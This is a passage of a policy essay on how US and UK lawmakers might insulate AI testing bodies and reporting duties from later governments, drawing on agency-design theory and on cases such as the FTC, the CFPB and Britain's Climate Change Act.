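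The centre stayed within NIST and kept working with developers. It renegotiated its earlier testing agreements and added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements let it test models before and after release. Its priorities changed more than its methods. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as AI adoption, the international use of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries.

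The centre has also lost much of its independence and openness, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August 2026. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. Two unnamed former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people quoted fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think closer ties could bring it more influence and money.

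The centre still advises companies on how to test models, but it no longer publishes the results of its own tests. NIST is accepting comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance about measuring "uplift", which is how much a model helps someone do something they otherwise couldn't. Similarly, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Buyers, courts and insurers cannot hold a company to the framework if they have not seen it.

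Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that CAISI has been sidelined, though it is not under threat. It had only a minor part in the government's decisions to put export controls on two Anthropic models and to delay, then approve, an OpenAI model. An office can therefore survive a change of government and keep its expert staff but still have little say in the government's most important decisions about AI.

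### Proposals to put the centre in statute

No statute establishes the centre, so an administration could close it without asking Congress. Members of both parties want to establish it in law. In February 2026 Todd Young and his co-sponsors introduced a new version of the Future of AI Innovation Act. Ted Cruz had blocked the earlier version as an extension of Biden's policy. Senator Young's office (2026) says the bill reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the centre's "pro-innovation rebranding". The draft Great American AI Act also contained a section on the centre.

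On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved a separate bill, Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

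Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The bill would authorise $20 million, but Congress would still decide the actual amount each year. A statute would prevent a president from abolishing the centre without Congress. The administration stopped publishing test results without abolishing the centre, so to bring them back Congress would also have to make publication one of the centre's legal duties.

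## Protecting a rule from the next government and what that costs

Legislators can write an AI testing centre's duties into a statute, but a later president will still choose who runs it. They can guard against that with insulation, meaning features that make a rule or an agency harder for a later government to change. The same features usually make the rule or agency harder for its supporters to fix.

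### Why lawmakers tie their own hands

In 1989 the political scientist Terry Moe argued that fear of losing power shapes how lawmakers build agencies. The groups that win a new law know that their opponents may later control the agency enforcing it. So they write detailed duties and deadlines instead of trusting officials' judgment, and they insulate the agency from politicians, including their own allies. They accept a slower and clumsier agency because their opponents could use a flexible one just as well after the next election.

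Most laws also need some votes from people who dislike them, and those people have reason to ask for an agency that doesn't work. When Congress set up the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, consumer groups got the independent body they wanted. But the law normally required the commission to invite outsiders to draft a safety standard before writing one itself. This was slow, and Congress dropped the requirement in 1981. The cap on technical experts in the House bill on the AI testing centre could weaken the centre in a similar way, whatever the bill's sponsors intended.

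Rui de Figueiredo, another political scientist, later added that a party that usually wins has little reason to insulate its policies, because it would mostly be restraining itself. Insulation most benefits groups that rarely hold power, such as AI safety advocates, who have seldom had a majority for binding rules.

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) uses "entrenchment" for anything that makes political change harder than it otherwise would be. Formal entrenchment works through legal rules on how change can be made, such as the large majorities needed to amend the US Constitution. Congress can't formally entrench an ordinary law, because American legislatures may not pass a statute that their successors cannot repeal.

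Functional entrenchment uses practical politics to protect a rule. Lawmakers can strengthen their allies, weaken their opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or move decisions to a body that listens to their side. For example, a coalition worried about the climate could create tradeable pollution permits, whose owners would defend the scheme, or give broad powers to a sympathetic environmental agency. Social Security has no special legal protection, but President Roosevelt designed it so that "no damn politician" could scrap it.

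### Duties in a statute

Writing a duty into a statute stops a president or minister from cancelling it alone. Federal agencies' AI inventories and California's SB 53 both have this protection. A later legislature can still repeal the duty, and repeal may take only a few months if the government has a legislative majority.

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 shows how long a statute can last under those conditions. It requires ministers to set legally binding five-year limits on emissions, and an independent Climate Change Committee advises them and reports on progress. David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, wanted independent experts to set the targets, but the act left that to the government, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean*.

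The act outlasted changes of governing party in 2010 and 2024. A Conservative government tightened it in 2019, when Theresa May made the target of net zero emissions by 2050 legally binding. But in October 2025 a later Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if the party returned to power (Wallace, 2025, *Tory leader pledges to scrap UK climate law*). A Conservative MP's motion to repeal it was on the Commons agenda for 2 September 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*), though such motions rarely become law. By December Badenoch was requiring would-be Conservative MPs to commit to scrapping the 2050 target (Bright, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch is a climate denier*).

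The act probably survived more because of agreement between the parties than because of its design. For most of their time in office from 2015, the Conservatives had enough MPs to repeal it, but they chose not to. The committee could embarrass ministers who missed a target, but it advises and does not dictate policy, as Ward (2025) stresses in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. It could not hold the Conservatives to the act once their leaders changed their minds.

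The possibility of going to court strengthened the act but also gave its opponents a grievance. *Climate Change Act Special Brief* (2025), which sets out the party's case for repeal, argues that legal challenges based on the act raised the cost of railway and airport projects and hindered the government's road plans. An AI law that citizens could use to stop data centres or public software projects could provoke the same reaction.

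### Commissioners with fixed terms

The traditional American way to protect a regulator is to put several commissioners in charge, give them fixed terms that end in different years, and forbid the president to dismiss them without a good reason. A new president then has to wait for vacancies to appoint new ones. But if an outgoing president who dislikes AI rules fills the posts with people who won't enforce them, the next president has to wait to replace those people too.

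In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with him by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled a 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules, investigates businesses and sues them. They said the Constitution gives that power to the president, who answers to voters for how officials use it.

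According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The Federal Reserve is the likely exception. In a companion case, the Supreme Court refused to suspend an order reinstating a Fed governor. Policy may now swing more from one administration to the next, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

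A federal AI commission that wrote rules and fined companies would look much more like the FTC than like a central bank, so Congress can no longer count on being able to protect its commissioners from dismissal by the president. The ruling has little effect on the SAFE AI Act, which would give its emergency powers to the commerce secretary, whom presidents could always dismiss. State agencies are still governed by their own states' constitutions. California's SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models, and a state could still try something similar.

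Congress can also require the Senate to confirm an agency's head, but presidents can get around this by appointing acting heads. In November 2025 Trump nominated a budget official with no background in consumer protection to lead the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Many people saw the nomination as a technical step to let the acting director, Russell Vought, stay longer, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate sends Levenbach nomination to be CFPB director back to President* (2026). The Senate returned the nomination in January without acting on it, and Vought could remain until August.

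### Money outside the yearly budget

An agency that doesn't depend on Congress for its yearly budget is harder to defund. The CFPB, created by the Dodd-Frank Act, had an unusually strong form of this protection. Its director asks the Federal Reserve for money, up to a cap that Congress originally set at 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labour costs. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–2 in May 2024, as Legis1 recounts.

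Nine months later the bureau nearly stopped working. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how the bureau issued stop-work orders, closed examinations of companies, and cancelled contracts and enforcement cases. According to PYMNTS, the bureau dismissed 17 of its 34 active enforcement actions and planned to cut about 88 percent of its staff.

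The bureau's funding didn't depend on yearly budget votes, but its director had to request the money, and Vought, now the director, argued that he could not. He relied on a Justice Department opinion that the Federal Reserve had no earnings to share while it was unprofitable (American Banker, *It's all on the line for the CFPB in 2026*). Three judges have since ruled against the administration, the latest in September (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). Congress could also change the funding formula. In July 2025 it lowered the formula's cap from 12 to 6.5 percent in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

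Even so, the bureau still exists. Its employees' union sued, and in June 2026 an appeals court blocked a plan to dismiss about two-thirds of the workforce, after an earlier attempt to cut up to 90 percent (Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026)). Banking Dive reported that the bureau had about 1,100 employees by July, down from 1,750 at the end of the Biden administration. Its finance chief told the court that it could afford to keep them indefinitely. But its leaders did not want it to do much, and AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026) described it as largely inoperable since Trump's return.

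A later administration may therefore find it easier to revive the CFPB than to build a new agency, but the funding formula did little for people whom lenders cheated in 2025. In AI, New York's new office is closest to the CFPB's model because developers pay part of its costs. Yearly appropriations fund the federal testing centre and most of the EU's AI Office.

### Enforcers outside the agency

If a regulator might stop enforcing a law, legislators can let individuals enforce it by suing. Illinois did this in 2008 with a law that lets people sue companies that collect biometric data, such as face scans, without consent. A governor can't stop these lawsuits by firing an official. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one over its photo-tagging software.

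The size of the payments also gave businesses a reason to organise, and in 2024 Illinois legislators limited how much each person could recover. Courts can also block private lawsuits. Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, people who sue in federal court over a broken rule must show that the violation caused them concrete harm. This is a serious obstacle for AI safety rules, because a company that skips a safety test may not have hurt anyone yet.

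California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets people injured by a violation sue. SB 53 and both of Colorado's AI acts leave enforcement to the state attorney general.

When several governments can enforce a rule, enforcement doesn't depend on finding an injured person. Dodd-Frank, for example, lets state attorneys general sue over some of the same abuses that the CFPB polices. Suppose a federal regulator refuses to act against an AI company that breaks the law, and ten states each have a one in five chance of suing. If they decide independently, there is about an 89 percent chance that at least one sues. In practice, attorneys general of the same party often act together, so their decisions aren't independent. Federal preemption can take this power away from the states entirely, which is one reason the dispute over state laws matters so much. The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between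 the AI Office and national authorities, though several of those authorities were late to start.

### Reports, reviews and expiry dates

A duty to report makes it harder for officials to neglect a law quietly. Colorado's attorney general will have to count enforcement cases each year, and California's technology department will have to advise on whom SB 53 should cover. But the official who must report may have something to hide. When GAO tried to find out what the CFPB was doing, the bureau cited lawsuits and declined to meet GAO's auditors or answer their questions. The bureau also owes Congress a report twice a year, but its acting director testified about one for the first time in July 2026, according to Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026). GAO could still reconstruct much of what happened from court files and public notices, so it helps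 if more than one institution holds the records.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. It removes outdated rules and can win over sceptics who would reject a permanent law. But it also means that inaction favours opponents, who only have to block renewal, while supporters need a new majority. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 without anyone having to repeal it. The federal order on driverless-car crash reports will expire in 2028 unless the regulator renews it.

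Supporters of safety rules can instead put the expiry date on the concessions companies won. Colorado's grace period for fixing violations mostly ends in 2030, so companies that want to keep it will have to ask legislators to extend it. A temporary override of state laws would work the same way.

### Binding future voters

Opponents of entrenchment object that people who elect a new government expect it to be able to change policy, and that their votes count for less if the last government has made change impractical. Levinson and Sachs argue that functional entrenchment, which leaves repeal legal but impractical, can have the same effect as the unrepealable statutes that American law forbids. They find the usual reasons for treating the two differently not fully persuasive. Advocates of AI rules might defend entrenchment by saying that repeal is always legally possible, but this argument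 makes that defence hard to accept. Levinson and Sachs also doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between entrenchment and ordinary politics, since any popular programme acquires defenders.

The objection seems much stronger against a protected ban on a type of model, which would stop later voters from getting a policy they want, than against a protected duty to disclose test results. Disclosure would cost companies some money, but voters could still choose a government that did nothing with the results.

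Moe's theory predicts that nervous coalitions will write detailed duties, which also age quickly. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After three years, a company would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, far below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶, to build a model as capable as the first ones the law covered.

A common response is to fix the duty and the enforcer in the statute and let officials revise the thresholds. This is better than fixing everything, but it fails in at least three situations. Officials who dislike the law can raise the threshold until the law covers nobody. Judges may object to how much Congress has left to officials. Gibson Dunn notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the *Slaughter* ruling, urged the court to develop limits on such delegation. The duty itself can also go out of date. If a law requires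 a report on each large model, officials can keep adjusting the size threshold and still miss a dangerous system made of many small models.

### Procedures that a successor can misuse

People who insulate rules from the next government assume that a hostile successor will want to weaken them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) considers a successor who finds the rules useful. It studies governments that use AI for their own decisions, such as whom to investigate. To make the AI's output legally defensible, these governments add fixed criteria, records, and checks that pass a proposed action or flag it to be delayed or blocked. A later government inherits these checks and can learn exactly which actions pass.

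In Peterson's example, a leader wants to use a regulator against political opponents while appearing to follow the law. Suppose this used to require the cooperation of 50 officials, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all 50 would cooperate and stay silent is about 8 percent. If a language model reviews the cases and only two officials have to cooperate, the chance rises to 90 percent. The two officials can also keep rewriting a weak case until it passes the model's review.

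Peterson's mathematical model leads to what he calls a codification dilemma. Clearer rules and better records at first make abuse easier to catch. Once they have deterred blatant violations, standardising the system further can increase the danger, because officials acting in bad faith learn its limits faster. Peterson wants designers to keep decisions visible to outsiders while making it harder for insiders to probe the system repeatedly. He doesn't conclude that governments should give up records or standards.

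This result is theoretical, and no government has provided a clean test of it. It applies only indirectly to rules for AI companies, but a similar danger could arise if a president gained the power to approve models before release, as the MONITOR Act proposes. A president could delay a critic's model for months by asking for one more test, while following the required procedures. If that power were hard to repeal, a successor could misuse it for longer.

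### Redesigning a reporting duty

President Biden's requirement that frontier developers report their safety tests ended when President Trump revoked the executive order that imposed it. Suppose Congress wanted a version that could pass all four parts of the survival test.

Congress would put the duty in a statute to keep the text in force. Passing the statute would take 60 votes in the Senate, so its sponsors would probably have to leave out stricter measures, such as a power to block releases. They would also find it harder to correct mistakes than a president would.

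To make the reporting duty apply on time, legislators could require the first reports 90 days after the bill becomes law and ask only for facts that developers already have: which large models they are training, what dangerous abilities they tested for, what they found and what went wrong. No one would have to wait for a technical standard, and opponents would have little time to seek a postponement. But without a standard, companies would describe their tests differently, so officials would struggle to compare the early reports.

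Keeping the duty as strong as when it passed is harder, because the threshold has to change. The statute could list what the reports must contain and let the regulator revise the threshold every year, provided it publishes its reasons. It could also require every revision to keep at least the five largest developers covered, so that a hostile official couldn't exempt the whole industry. But if only three companies were building dangerous models, the other two would have to file reports that helped nobody. The regulator could add new kinds of system to the list but not remove any, which would slowly make the reports longer.

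To fund enforcement, the statute could charge each covered developer a fee, paid directly to the regulator. The CFPB's experience suggests that no one should have to request the money. The fee would make the regulator depend on the companies it oversees, and Congress could still cut it. Willingness to enforce also matters more than funding, so the statute could let state attorneys general sue any company that failed to file. Letting them judge the quality of reports as well would catch more evasion, but developers might then face fifty interpretations of the same law. If states could enforce only the filing requirement and its deadline, a hostile federal regulator could accept worthless reports and no state could challenge them.

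Developers would also have to publish a summary of each report themselves, so that a government could not hide the results by closing a website. The summaries would reveal some weaknesses to criminals and rivals, but leaving these weaknesses out would make the summaries less informative.

Peterson's warning also suggests limiting what officials can do with the reports, which would give a government a lot of information about companies it might want to punish. The statute could forbid officials to use the reports for anything other than their intended purpose and require a record of everyone who opens one. It could also give the regulator no power to stop a release because of a report. Withholding that power would protect companies from a vindictive president, but in an emergency the regulator would need authority from another law.

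Sponsors who needed a few more votes could offer a review every three years instead of an expiry date. If Congress ignored the review, the reporting duty would continue. A president who disliked the duty could still leave the reports unread, but the companies would have to keep writing them, and anyone could read the summaries.
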